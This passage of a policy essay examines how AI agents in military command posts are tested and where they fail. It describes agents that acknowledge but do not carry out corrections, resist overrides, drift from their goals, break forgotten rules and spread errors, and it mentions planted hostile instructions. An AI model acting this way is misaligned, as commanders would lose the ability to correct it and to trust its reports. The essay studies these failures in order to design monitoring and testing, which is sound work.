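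The committee also found a more basic difficulty in deciding what to test against. A requirement for an aircraft can specify a speed or a range. It is harder to specify what counts as good enough for a model whose performance varies with the data it receives, and harder still once the model is part of a larger system. The National Academies wrote at the time that most AI models did not learn by themselves in the field. An agent that carries memory from one watch to the next makes it even harder to specify what counts as good enough.

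The committee warned that the risks of staying "frozen in place" on AI testing would grow. It did not recommend slowing down, and it cautioned that treating AI like hardware would cause needless delay. Rigid requirements could even lead a force to reject a better-than-expected system for missing one narrow target. The committee recommended that designers, testers and users work together throughout a system's life. The Army later did something similar with NGC2, but the committee also wanted common standards and a senior official with the power to enforce them.

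Concern about evidence extends beyond the United States. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts drew up in almost two years of unofficial talks. One practice is to test the whole system, including its links to older equipment, as well as its components. Another is to identify catastrophic errors in advance and plan how to prevent, detect and remedy them, especially in strategic command and control. The experts also advise states to follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience, approaching products with unknown effects through "caution, pause, and review".

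The fuller text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), adds that red teams should look for errors that nobody has anticipated. For generative AI in critical decision support, it calls for errors to stay within "negligible limits" that testers specify and assess. It gives no number, and an error rate that is negligible for summarising reports could be disastrous for identifying aircraft. The practices don't bind any government, but they show that experts from rival powers can agree on a cautious standard, which slightly weakens the argument that only one side would ever accept the delay.

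### Whether this standard would stop all fielding

Supporters of fast fielding can use the findings of Richard and colleagues to argue against waiting for evidence. If the published methods cannot support broad claims about agents, a force that waits for such evidence may wait forever while its enemies field their own agents. Some statements of the evidence-first view are open to this objection. Schmidt and colleagues, for example, write that nobody should trust an algorithm in battle until testers have stressed it "in every way feasible", a standard testers may never meet because they can always find another feasible test. But they also favour limited early releases that a unit can quickly reverse, so they do not expect testing to finish before soldiers start using the software.

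Tate and colleagues have a better answer, which is that a narrow claim about a system can justify a narrow use of it. They compare fielding to a driving licence, which does not prove that its holder will never crash. A licence for a car also does not cover a bus. Their example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route and has trouble avoiding obstacles in high winds. The force could license it first for light winds over flat terrain, then for strong winds or obstructed terrain but not both, and finally for general use. If the drone is useful enough under the first licence, "limited fielding is justified", and experience in the field then provides evidence for the next licence.

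The coastal command post could proceed in the same way, first using the agents to summarise the air picture while the crew kept its own. If the evidence supported it, the agents could next recommend interceptors against ballistic missiles when no friendly aircraft were in the zone. Recommendations during a mixed raid, with strike aircraft returning, would come last. An exercise like the Army's in the Mojave could supply some of the evidence, provided the testers wrote down the claim beforehand and recorded errors as well as speed.

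This answers the charge that the standard forbids everything, but meeting the standard is still a burden. Tate and colleagues judged that the methods available in 2016 were not good enough to field autonomous systems that learn, and an agent with a lasting memory has some of the same problems. They also note that each design change takes work to make and more work to license the system again. Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models adds to the burden. If a claim names the model version, as it should, someone has to review the assurance case every time the model changes, so the newest model has to wait unless the reviews become very fast.

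Unlike the weather, an enemy can also exploit the limits on what agents are licensed to do. An enemy who learns that the agents cannot help during a mixed raid has a reason to launch one. Richard and colleagues make a related point about self-driving cars, whose makers can list the roads, speeds and weather in which a car should work. Nobody can list the conditions of a battle so neatly. A force that fields agents for narrow uses therefore has to keep its crews practised in the older procedures, because crews will need those procedures most in the crowded, confused attacks for which commanders wanted the agents.

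## The case for keeping some decisions away from AI agents

Under staged licensing, an AI agent could eventually earn the last licence, which would let it choose targets or fire weapons without a person's approval. Some governments and campaigners think no agent should ever get that licence, however well it performs in tests.

Part of their case concerns reliability. Staff can correct a bad supply forecast the next day, but they cannot undo a missile strike on the wrong building. The published test methods also cannot show that an agent would choose targets well in a battle its testers did not foresee. That is a strong reason to withhold the licence today, but better evidence could remove the objection. To gather that evidence, a force could run an agent alongside its officers for years, record which targets it would have chosen, and have investigators compare its choices with the officers'.

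### Objections that test results cannot answer

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians, to take feasible precautions, and not to attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no common unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage. Suppose a strike on the launcher in the coastal example would probably kill two people in a nearby farmhouse. Whether that is excessive depends on how likely the launcher is to fire again and what it would hit, and experienced lawyers could disagree. Testers can measure how often an agent agrees with a panel of lawyers, but the panel may be wrong.

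Many who want limits also argue that the law requires a person to make this judgement, so an agent whose answers always matched the panel's would still not satisfy the law. Their opponents reply that the law binds the commander, not the weapon, and that a commander can make the judgement in advance, when switching a system on for a certain area and period. This works if the commander can foresee what the system will attack, but it works badly for an agent that picks its own sources and reorders its priorities, because the commander would be approving attacks that nobody has yet described.

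The moral objection is about who answers for a wrongful death. Suppose an agent mistakes the farmhouse for a command post and the family dies. The commander relied on a system that had passed its tests, the developers met their specification, and the testers reported honestly. Punishing the software would make no sense. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it is wrong to use such a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. A government could name a responsible officer beforehand, and commanders already answer for much that they don't do themselves. But it would hardly be fair to blame an officer who could neither foresee nor prevent the mistake.

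Campaigners also object that nobody should die because a program matched a pattern, without any person having considered whether to kill them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, calls this "digital dehumanisation" on the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*. The objection may be too broad, since artillery shells and landmines can also kill people whom nobody considered individually, although many states have banned anti-personnel mines.

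All these objections are hardest to defend when an agent makes fewer mistakes than people do. If officers chose the wrong target in 1 attack in 100 and the agent in 1 in 1,000, keeping the decision with officers would mean about 90 more attacks on the wrong target over 10,000 attacks. No test can settle whether to hand over the decision in that case. Someone who objects only to unreliable agents should hand it over, while someone who objects on principle has to accept the additional wrong attacks to keep human judgement, much as a person might want a human judge in court even if software made fewer errors.

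### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has held since 2021 that states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It proposes that all other autonomous weapons be used under human supervision, with limits on the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use. Better testing could show that a particular weapon is predictable, but the proposed ban on targeting people would still apply. The organisation defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, so its proposals don't cover an agent that only recommends targets.

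In 2023 the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General called on states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, a deadline the states will almost certainly miss. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiations. More than 100 states wanted new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed for a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. But all 128 parties have to agree. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026), so the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. Jurist's *UN arms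 conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The lack of a treaty matters because the Department of War wants the law to be the only limit on how it uses AI. In its January 2026 strategy, the department told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also gave them 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

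Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on two uses of its model Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It had agreed to drop its other restrictions, according to its later court petition, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026).

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two refusals. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. On weapons, he mainly argues that current AI is "simply not reliable enough" and that proper guardrails do not exist yet. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and says the Pentagon turned down his offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. On weapons, Anthropic is therefore closer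 to those who want evidence first than to those who want a permanent ban.

According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also argued that the boundaries of autonomous weaponry are too unclear to settle case by case with a company, and that the military has its own standards for the tools it buys. Those standards include Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon is right that the boundaries are unclear. If an agent on the coast picks the interceptors and an officer presses a button every few seconds, people could reasonably disagree about whether the weapon is autonomous. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the exceptions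 covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no role in operational decisions.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which shuts it out of military contracts. He later did so under two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. In September, a Washington appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News reported in *Federal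 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. By then the Pentagon had cleared seven more vendors for its most secret networks, and it had planned to move all its classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

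Testers could investigate the majority's worry about shutdowns. An agent that refuses an order during a raid has failed, whatever its reason, and they could count how often that happens in tests. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission, and it states in its petition that it cannot shut Claude down on classified systems. A commander could not learn from either statement how often the model itself would refuse an order.

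### When advice amounts to a decision

Anthropic's exception covered only weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the Iran campaign, which began just after the dispute became public, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten teams reviewing targets around the clock would have had a little over 14 minutes for each. The public figures do not show how many people reviewed the list or how long they took.

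Officers may accept nearly all of an agent's advice because the advice is good or because they have stopped checking it, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show which. The difference is whether they would notice bad advice, which depends on their having time, an independent source of information and real freedom to refuse. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates invite too much deference. An officer who lacks the means to disagree still signs the order and carries the legal responsibility, but the agent has in effect made the choice.

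A rule that reserves only the final approval for people still lets the agent filter which targets they see. To keep the choice of targets with people, a force would also have to control that filtering, for example by having analysts search part of the same data without the agent.

### The Controllability Trap

If human control can weaken while a person remains in the loop, a force might try to measure how much control is left. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a way to do this, based on six ways officers could lose control of AI agents. The middle column of this table applies these six ways to the invented coastal command post.

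| Failure | Example | Preventive measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | An officer says "protect the port", and the agent takes this to include firing at anything unidentified nearby. | Operators write down what sample orders mean, a red team adds misleading context, and testers score how far the agent's reading departs from the intended one. |
| Correction absorption | The strike planner acknowledges an order to drop a target but keeps most of its sensors on it. | Testers compare the change in behaviour with the change that the officer ordered. |
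| Belief resistance | The identification agent insists that the silent aircraft is hostile after an officer has identified it as friendly. | The agent reports its confidence and sources, flags disagreements and defers to an explicit override. |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small authorised steps add up to a strike that is hard to call off. | Each action uses up part of a budget, and the agent stops for approval when it has spent the budget. |
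| State divergence | A new watch gives orders based on an outdated idea of what the agents are doing. | The agent briefs officers regularly and takes only reversible actions if they do not confirm. |
| Cascade severance | One agent receives false data and behaves oddly, and the others become defensive and harder to correct. | Agents report odd behaviour to an operator instead of reacting on their own. |

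To detect a loss of control during a mission, software scores each of the six from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest as the overall score, so five scores of 0.9 and one of 0.5 give 0.5. The software also sends small, harmless orders that look routine to check whether the agents still obey.

When the score falls below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they go into a safe state, such as returning to base or powering down. Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so the agents cannot get around them by arguing. Operators can also reset an agent's beliefs and have it rebuild them from approved sources, or cut an unresponsive agent off from the others. Any fall below 0.6 leads to a review afterwards.

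Sahoo did not test the framework and acknowledges that its measures still need calibrating against real data. The paper instead works through an imaginary mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false data about a valuable target, and the commander tells them to ignore it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The overall score drops to 0.58, and the software restricts all the drones.

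The example has a flaw in how it scores obedience. Sahoo divides the drone's 0.4 by a target of 0.6, which gives 0.67, but the figures for the start of the mission imply a target of 1, which would have given 0.4. The 0.58 comes from the gap between what the drones and the commander believe. If obedience had been the only problem, the score would have stayed above 0.6, and a drone that ignored most of an order would have kept its full freedom of action.

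The framework also does not settle which decisions people should make. Sending a weapons release authorisation uses 1 unit of the budget, so an agent with the same 5-unit budget as each drone could send five before it had to stop. Sahoo proposes an outright ban only for nuclear decisions.

### Raids that leave little time

A cruise missile that flies at 250 metres a second and first appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives in two minutes. If ten arrive together, an officer who handles them one at a time has 12 seconds for each, which is too short to weigh much. Requiring a separate decision for every missile could let some through. Sahoo's safeguards would also work poorly here. If the officer were too busy to confirm a briefing, the agents would enter a restricted mode during the raid, and a missile battery under attack is not safe when powered down.

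Navies faced this problem before AI agents existed. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has mounted on ships since 1980, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. People decide in advance what it may shoot at, where and for how long. The Red Cross has proposed similar limits, so one can oppose autonomous attacks on people and still accept a gun that shoots down missiles.

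But this precedent supports only fixed rules that people have set beforehand, not letting an agent set or change the rules or decide when to switch the automatic mode on. On the coast, the commander could let the batteries fire automatically at tracks that climb and fall like ballistic missiles, since no friendly aircraft flies that way. The cruise missiles are harder to cover with a rule because they approach from roughly the same direction as the four returning aircraft, one of which cannot identify itself. If the rule is loose enough to stop every missile, the batteries might also shoot down that aircraft. The commander can accept that risk, or keep the batteries under manual control in that sector and accept that some missiles may hit the port. An agent could estimate both risks, but the commander would still have to choose between them before the raid.

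Strikes on ground targets usually leave more time to decide. A suspected command post in a farmhouse will normally still be there in an hour, so officers have time to find out who else is inside. A mobile launcher is an exception, because it may drive away within minutes and may then fire another missile.

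## How AI agents can fail when they coordinate air defence and strikes

In the coastal example, the agents can recommend shooting down a friendly aircraft even if none of them makes an obvious mistake. Like the example, the continuation below is invented, including its times and distances.

### A corridor that moved

The strike planner originally plans to bring the four aircraft home along a corridor north of the port. At 02:31, half an hour before they are due, a patrol boat with anti-aircraft missiles appears beneath the corridor. The planner moves the corridor 15 kilometres south, the strike officer approves the change, and the planner records it in the shared memory. The planner also sends the orchestrator a summary saying that the strike succeeded, the aircraft will return on time, and the corridor has moved because of a new threat.

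The orchestrator is briefing the identification agent on a dozen matters, so it shortens this to one line, which correctly says that the aircraft will return on time but leaves out the corridor. At 02:45 the watch changes, and the software writes a handover note based on an older plan, giving the northern corridor. The identification agent now finds two corridors in the shared memory and wrongly uses the northern one because it has the later time.

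Shortly after 03:00, four tracks appear in the south. Three of the aircraft send the correct transponder codes, and the agent labels them friendly. The fourth, which is damaged, sends nothing. It is flying low, well behind the others and outside the only corridor the agent recognises, on roughly the same bearing as the cruise missiles. The agent labels it "probably hostile, possible cruise missile". The orchestrator passes this on as "hostile cruise missile", the allocation agent chooses an interceptor, and the air defence officer has a minute to review a recommendation to fire.

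The runtime constraint against engaging tracks in the return corridor does not help, because it takes the corridor from the same handover note. Air defences have shot down friendly aircraft before, as when Patriot batteries shot down two in 2003, but agents add new ways for this to happen.

Testers who had examined each part separately, with the inputs it received that night, would have found little wrong:

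| Part | What it did | What its own test would report |
|---|---|---|
| Strike planner | Moved the corridor away from a threat and recorded the change | Pass: the route is safe and an officer approved it |
| Orchestrator, briefing | Shortened the planner's summary | Pass: the briefing is short and contains no false statement |
| Shared memory | Stored and returned both corridors | Pass: every stored item came back intact |
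| Identification agent | Labelled a silent, low track outside the corridor "probably hostile" | Pass: the label follows from the corridor supplied |
| Allocation agent | Matched an interceptor to a hostile cruise missile | Pass: the choice suits the target |
| Runtime constraint | Allowed an engagement outside the corridor it held | Pass: it blocks every track inside that corridor |

A test of the whole system could also miss the fault if it checked only the final recommendation. If all four transponders had worked, the agent would have labelled the aircraft friendly from their codes. The recommendation would have been correct and the testers would have recorded a success, even though the agent was using the wrong corridor. To find the fault, they would have had to read the agent's trajectory or happen to test a moved corridor and a broken transponder together.

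### Failures in civilian agent teams

Researchers have run agents in simulated military tasks, but most measurements of how agents fail come from civilian work such as programming, office tasks and simulated share trading. These measurements are therefore weak evidence of how often each failure would occur in a command post, but stronger evidence that the failures are real and have identifiable causes.

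Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, drew up a widely used catalogue. They collected runs from seven open-source systems in which several agents share a task, mostly in programming and mathematics. The records averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Human experts annotated them without a fixed list of faults and built the list as they went. At first the annotators hardly agreed on what they were seeing, with a score of 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. After they had rewritten the definitions, the score rose to 0.88. The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups, with these shares of the failures in about 200 runs:

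- Poor specification accounted for 42 per cent. Agents disobeyed the task or their role, repeated steps, lost the conversation history or did not know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents accounted for 37 per cent. Agents restarted a conversation, failed to ask for clarification, wandered off the task, withheld information, ignored what another agent had told them, or acted against their own reasoning.
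- Weak verification accounted for 21 per cent. Agents stopped too early, or checked the result incompletely or wrongly.

The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* extends the data to more than 1,600 runs. In the coastal example, the orchestrator's briefing would count as withheld information, and the failure to compare the two corridors would count as incomplete verification. The shares measure only how often failures occurred, so a repeated step counts as much as a lost corridor.

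The models in these experiments are also old. Six of the systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed on 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks, and current models would do much better. Cemri and colleagues expect some of the failures to persist with better models, because organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured. They rewrote the roles and structure of one system, ChatDev, and its results improved by 15.6 per cent, but it was still unreliable. This supports their view only weakly, since they did not repeat the test with a much stronger model.

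*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same catalogue to agents that carry out investigations, using newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, 66 per cent of the failed runs contained a check that approved something false, against 14 per cent of the successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. A tester who graded only the answers would have counted all of that model's successful runs as sound, even though half contained such a check. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so testers cannot rely on the software to alert them.

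The catalogue of 14 failures fits a single command post better than a coalition. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the catalogue was drawn from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the 14 failures cannot occur, and different ones occur instead, when each agent keeps its data private and serves a different principal, as allied systems would.

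### Errors that grow along a trajectory

Long runs give small errors many chances to occur. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 50 steps right is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. For 100 steps, it is about 37 per cent. A component test of single steps would still correctly show 99 per cent reliability.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work for long periods, treats this compounding as a pressure on every part of their design, but also notes that the simple model is not always accurate. The model overestimates failure when agents recover from errors. If they repair nine errors in ten before any harm follows, the share of steps that leave a lasting error falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and 95 per cent of 50-step runs end without one. Many errors are also harmless, such as a failed database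 query that the agent repeats.

Errors may also cluster. Suppose that one run in ten involves a mixed raid, and that the agents get each step right 90 per cent of the time in those runs and never err in the others. The average is still 99 per cent per step, and about 90 per cent of all runs are flawless, much better than 60 per cent. But only about 1 mixed raid in 200 is flawless. The system would fail almost every time in the situation where the commander most wants it, and the overall figure would not show this.

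The simple model can also be too optimistic, because an early error can make later ones more likely. Once the identification agent has adopted the northern corridor, each of its later steps starts from a false premise. Recovery depends on something looking wrong, but an outdated corridor looks the same as a valid one.

### False and hostile information

An enemy can mislead an agent by planting a document with a hidden instruction, or just by forging a message that says a corridor has closed. Richard and colleagues note that the usual checks on incoming data do not help much against this. These checks confirm that a message has the right format and values within range, and a well-made forgery passes both.

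Tests that use only clean data miss failures caused by bad data. Adding false data only partly fixes this, because the agent chooses its sources. Suppose testers jam one radar to measure the effect on identification, and the agent turns to an intelligence database instead. If it then mislabels a track, the testers cannot easily tell whether the jamming or the database caused the error. In another run, the agent might label the track correctly only because it never opened a document the testers had poisoned. Testers who checked only the final answer would wrongly conclude that the agent had resisted the attack.

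Agents also supply false information without enemy interference. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes three ways in which an agent's action can depart from the user's request. The agent may pick the wrong tool, for example by sending someone $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from them. It may pick the right tool but fill in a value that nothing in its context supports. Or it may receive a vague order, such as "handle" some parking tickets, and choose one reading without asking. On the coast, an officer might tell the strike planner to reopen the northern corridor "once it's safe", and the planner might enter 04:00 because the form requires a time. Every agent that read the form afterwards would treat 04:00 as a fact.

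She and colleagues asked AI models to judge whether recorded actions matched the user's request. On one set of civilian tasks, the models wrongly accepted 44 per cent of the actions that did not match. When software made the models trace each part of an action back to evidence, the figure fell to 2 per cent. On a second set, the same step cut it only from 32 to 19 per cent. Reviewers can therefore often detect an invented value, but they will miss many if they ask only whether the action looks reasonable.

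### Outdated memory and forgotten rules

A memory can become false without anyone contradicting it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but the assistant should infer this and not suggest a bicycle route. They built 400 such cases from everyday topics and tested each with a direct question about whether the old fact still held, a question that assumed it did, and a request for help that depended on the new situation. The best of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55 per cent right overall. Models often found the new information but failed to act on it. Similarly, a report of a patrol boat beneath an air corridor means that the corridor is unsafe, even if the report never mentions the corridor.

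An agent can also err by updating a fact but not the conclusions it drew from that fact. If the corridor moves, the agent should also update which batteries must hold their fire and which interceptors are free. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, tested whether agents make such updates, using conversations about research, shopping and personal finance. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method gave the current answer about 20 per cent of the time. A method that recorded which facts depended on which others raised this to 36 per cent. Better retrieval would not have fully solved the problem, because the model still failed 36 of 306 questions in a separate test that gave it every relevant fact. AI judges attributed 16 of those failures to outdated information, but human annotators tended to do so less often, so 16 is probably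 an upper limit.

The agent followed the handover note on the coast because the note looked newer. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) measured this effect with tasks such as booking a meeting room, where the model saw an authoritative calendar entry with the right room and a stored note with the wrong one. The largest model tested in detail ignored a plain outdated note every time, but followed it every time when the researchers made it look newer and otherwise more credible. Dating the note one day after the calendar entry was enough to cause most of the increase. The larger models read the dates correctly but treated a recent date as proof that the content was current.

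These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and they read fixed text instead of querying live tools. Larger models may do better. But accuracy was close to perfect at every model size when software determined which value was current before either value reached the model. This suggests that a sensible design for a command post would keep a single controlled record of the corridor that no handover note could override.

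The crew on a new watch can also mistake the agent's earlier guesses for observations. If the agent stored the label "tanker, friendly" based only on a track's speed, it would still pass a memory test, because the test would check whether the label came back unchanged and not what it was based on.

Standing rules can disappear in much the same way. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces older parts with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what happens to rules in those older parts, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Seven models never broke a rule while it was still in their history, but after one round of summarising they broke the rules in 30 per cent of cases. They did so in 38 per cent of cases where the summary had dropped the rule, while the main check found no violations where the summary had kept it.

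The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. An agent running on GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of cases with its own summaries and in 53 per cent with summaries by a DeepSeek model. Testing the acting agent alone would have missed the cause. Violations of local rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms that the models had already learned in training. "Hold fire in the southern sector until the aircraft have landed" is a local rule, and no model will have learned it in training. In Chen's tests, violations fell to zero when software put the exact text of the rule back after every summary. Short tests would not reveal the problem, because the history would not grow long enough to need a summary.

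### Drift from the commander's intent

The commander on the coast wants to protect two sites and reduce further launches. Suppose launches continue all night and appear in every report. The orchestrator moves one radar from the port to the search for launchers, then a patrol of fighters, then some of the staff's attention. Each move is reasonable on its own, but by morning the port has little protection, though nobody decided to leave it that way. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that goal drift is hard to catch in real time because it emerges from "locally plausible actions".

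Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made early measurements of goal drift in a simulated investment firm. They told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal but didn't order it to switch. All four models drifted to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the hardest setting. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced the drift considerably.

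Newer models resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test and found almost no drift over 30 steps, except in the older GPT-4o-mini. But when they let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and then gave its history to newer models, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the inherited drift across the variations tested. Some of the others recognised the right goal and bought the right shares, but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

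A command post creates the same situation whenever it replaces an agent, or gives a second agent a task along with the first agent's notes. The new agent may plan well from then on and still leave the fighters where its predecessor sent them. A component test that started the new agent with an empty history would show no drift.

These experiments had clear goals, and departures from them could be measured. In war, a justified change of priorities can look the same as a misreading of the commander's intent. Testers who examined only the final plan could judge it well made without knowing whether it served the right purpose. They would also need to know what the commander wanted and what information the agent had when it changed course.

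### Sound plans that conflict

Sub-agents can conflict even when all their facts are right, unlike in the example of the two corridors, where somebody could have looked up the disputed fact. Suppose the strike planner assigns two fighters to escort the returning aircraft, while the allocation agent assumes the same fighters will patrol over the port and therefore holds fewer interceptors in reserve there. An expert could approve either plan on its own, but together they leave the port short of protection at three in the morning.

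This failure comes from dividing the work among sub-agents. Each sub-agent optimises its own part and reports a conclusion, usually without all the assumptions behind it. The orchestrator can compare only what it receives, and a summary such as "port covered until 04:00" leaves out any assumptions about fighters. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the general problem that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that all work as designed.

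A whole-system exercise will expose the double-booked fighters only if missiles arrive while the fighters are away. If the raid comes an hour later, the port is safe and the test appears to succeed. Repeating the exercise helps, but outcomes vary from run to run anyway. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which seven reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. That variation could easily hide a conflict that slightly raises the risk to the port. Directly comparing the assumptions in the plans, before anyone carries them out, would find the conflict without a raid.

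### Errors that gain authority

On the coast, the orchestrator changed "probably hostile, possible cruise missile" to "hostile cruise missile" in a single relay. The new version was shorter and easier to act on, and the allocation agent had no reason to doubt it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains how such errors spread. Agents treat what other agents tell them as a premise, repetition makes a claim look well supported, and unverified claims enter shared memory, where other agents later retrieve them.

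Repetition is dangerous because copies look like independent evidence. Suppose the silent track has a 20 per cent chance of being hostile, and that a report calling it hostile is four times as likely if it is hostile as if it is not. One such report raises the chance to 50 per cent. Three independent reports would raise it to 94 per cent. But if the identification agent, the orchestrator and the handover note all repeat one original guess, the chance is still 50 per cent. An officer who sees three matching entries could reasonably think the matter settled.

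*From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines the end state as a false consensus, in which the share of agents that accept a false claim rises above a threshold and stays there for several rounds. This definition distinguishes a lasting failure from temporary confusion that the agents clear up themselves, which a test that ended after one exchange could not do.

Asking agents to criticise each other does not always help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports case studies in which teams of agents estimated probabilities. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These cases show that discussion among agents can remove a warning an officer needs to see, but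 as single cases they do not show how common the pattern is.

How far an error spreads also depends on how the agents are connected. It may fade if several agents with separate sources compare their findings, and may grow if everything passes through one orchestrator. Richard and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that the layout affects the spread more than the error itself does. A tester who examines only the final recommendation can see the confidence attached to it but not how the agents reached it, and so cannot distinguish a well-founded "hostile" label from one that began as a guess.

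### Agents built on one model

A force might add a second agent to check the first one's identifications. Suppose the first agent mislabels 2 per cent of difficult tracks and the checker misses a tenth of those mistakes. If the two fail independently, 0.2 per cent of difficult tracks get through with a wrong label. If they run on the same model and tend to mislabel the same tracks, the checker may miss nearly all the mistakes. The error rate would then stay close to 2 per cent, and the checker would reassure the command post while adding little protection.

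Richard and colleagues warn that fleets of agents built on one or two models can fail together for the same reason, and that testing a single system cannot reveal this. They cite research on image and language systems in which sharing a model made the outcomes of supposedly separate decisions more alike. If command posts along a coast shared a model, an enemy who found a flight pattern that it mistook for a civilian airliner's could use that pattern against all of them on the same night. Every site's test record might still show a low error rate, because the records would show average errors and not how often the sites failed at the same time.

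None of the studies cited here has measured shared failure in command systems, so its size is unknown. Buying models from several suppliers should reduce shared failure, but different models may have learned from similar data, and on the coast they would all read the same radars and the same handover note. Mixing models also creates risks. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, the newer models went wrong when they continued another model's work, and in Chen's, the otherwise careful GLM agent broke rules because a different model had summarised its history. A checker that uses a different model is most useful when it also has its own source of information, such as a direct query to the strike aircraft's last reported positions.

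## What simulated military tasks have shown

Most of the failures described so far come from civilian tasks, where no enemy is trying to get past the agents. Some researchers have instead let language models direct simulated forces or advise on the use of force. The experiment closest to the coastal example is a game in which a small team guards an area against intruders while its radio messages go missing.

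### Guarding an area over a bad network

In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026), four defenders guard an area against two or four intruders. A defender stops an intruder by ramming it, which puts both out of action. Once per simulated second, a language model chooses whether a defender should chase an intruder, hold a station near the area or go scouting, and conventional software does the flying. The game counts as a breach if an intruder enters the area within 40 seconds.

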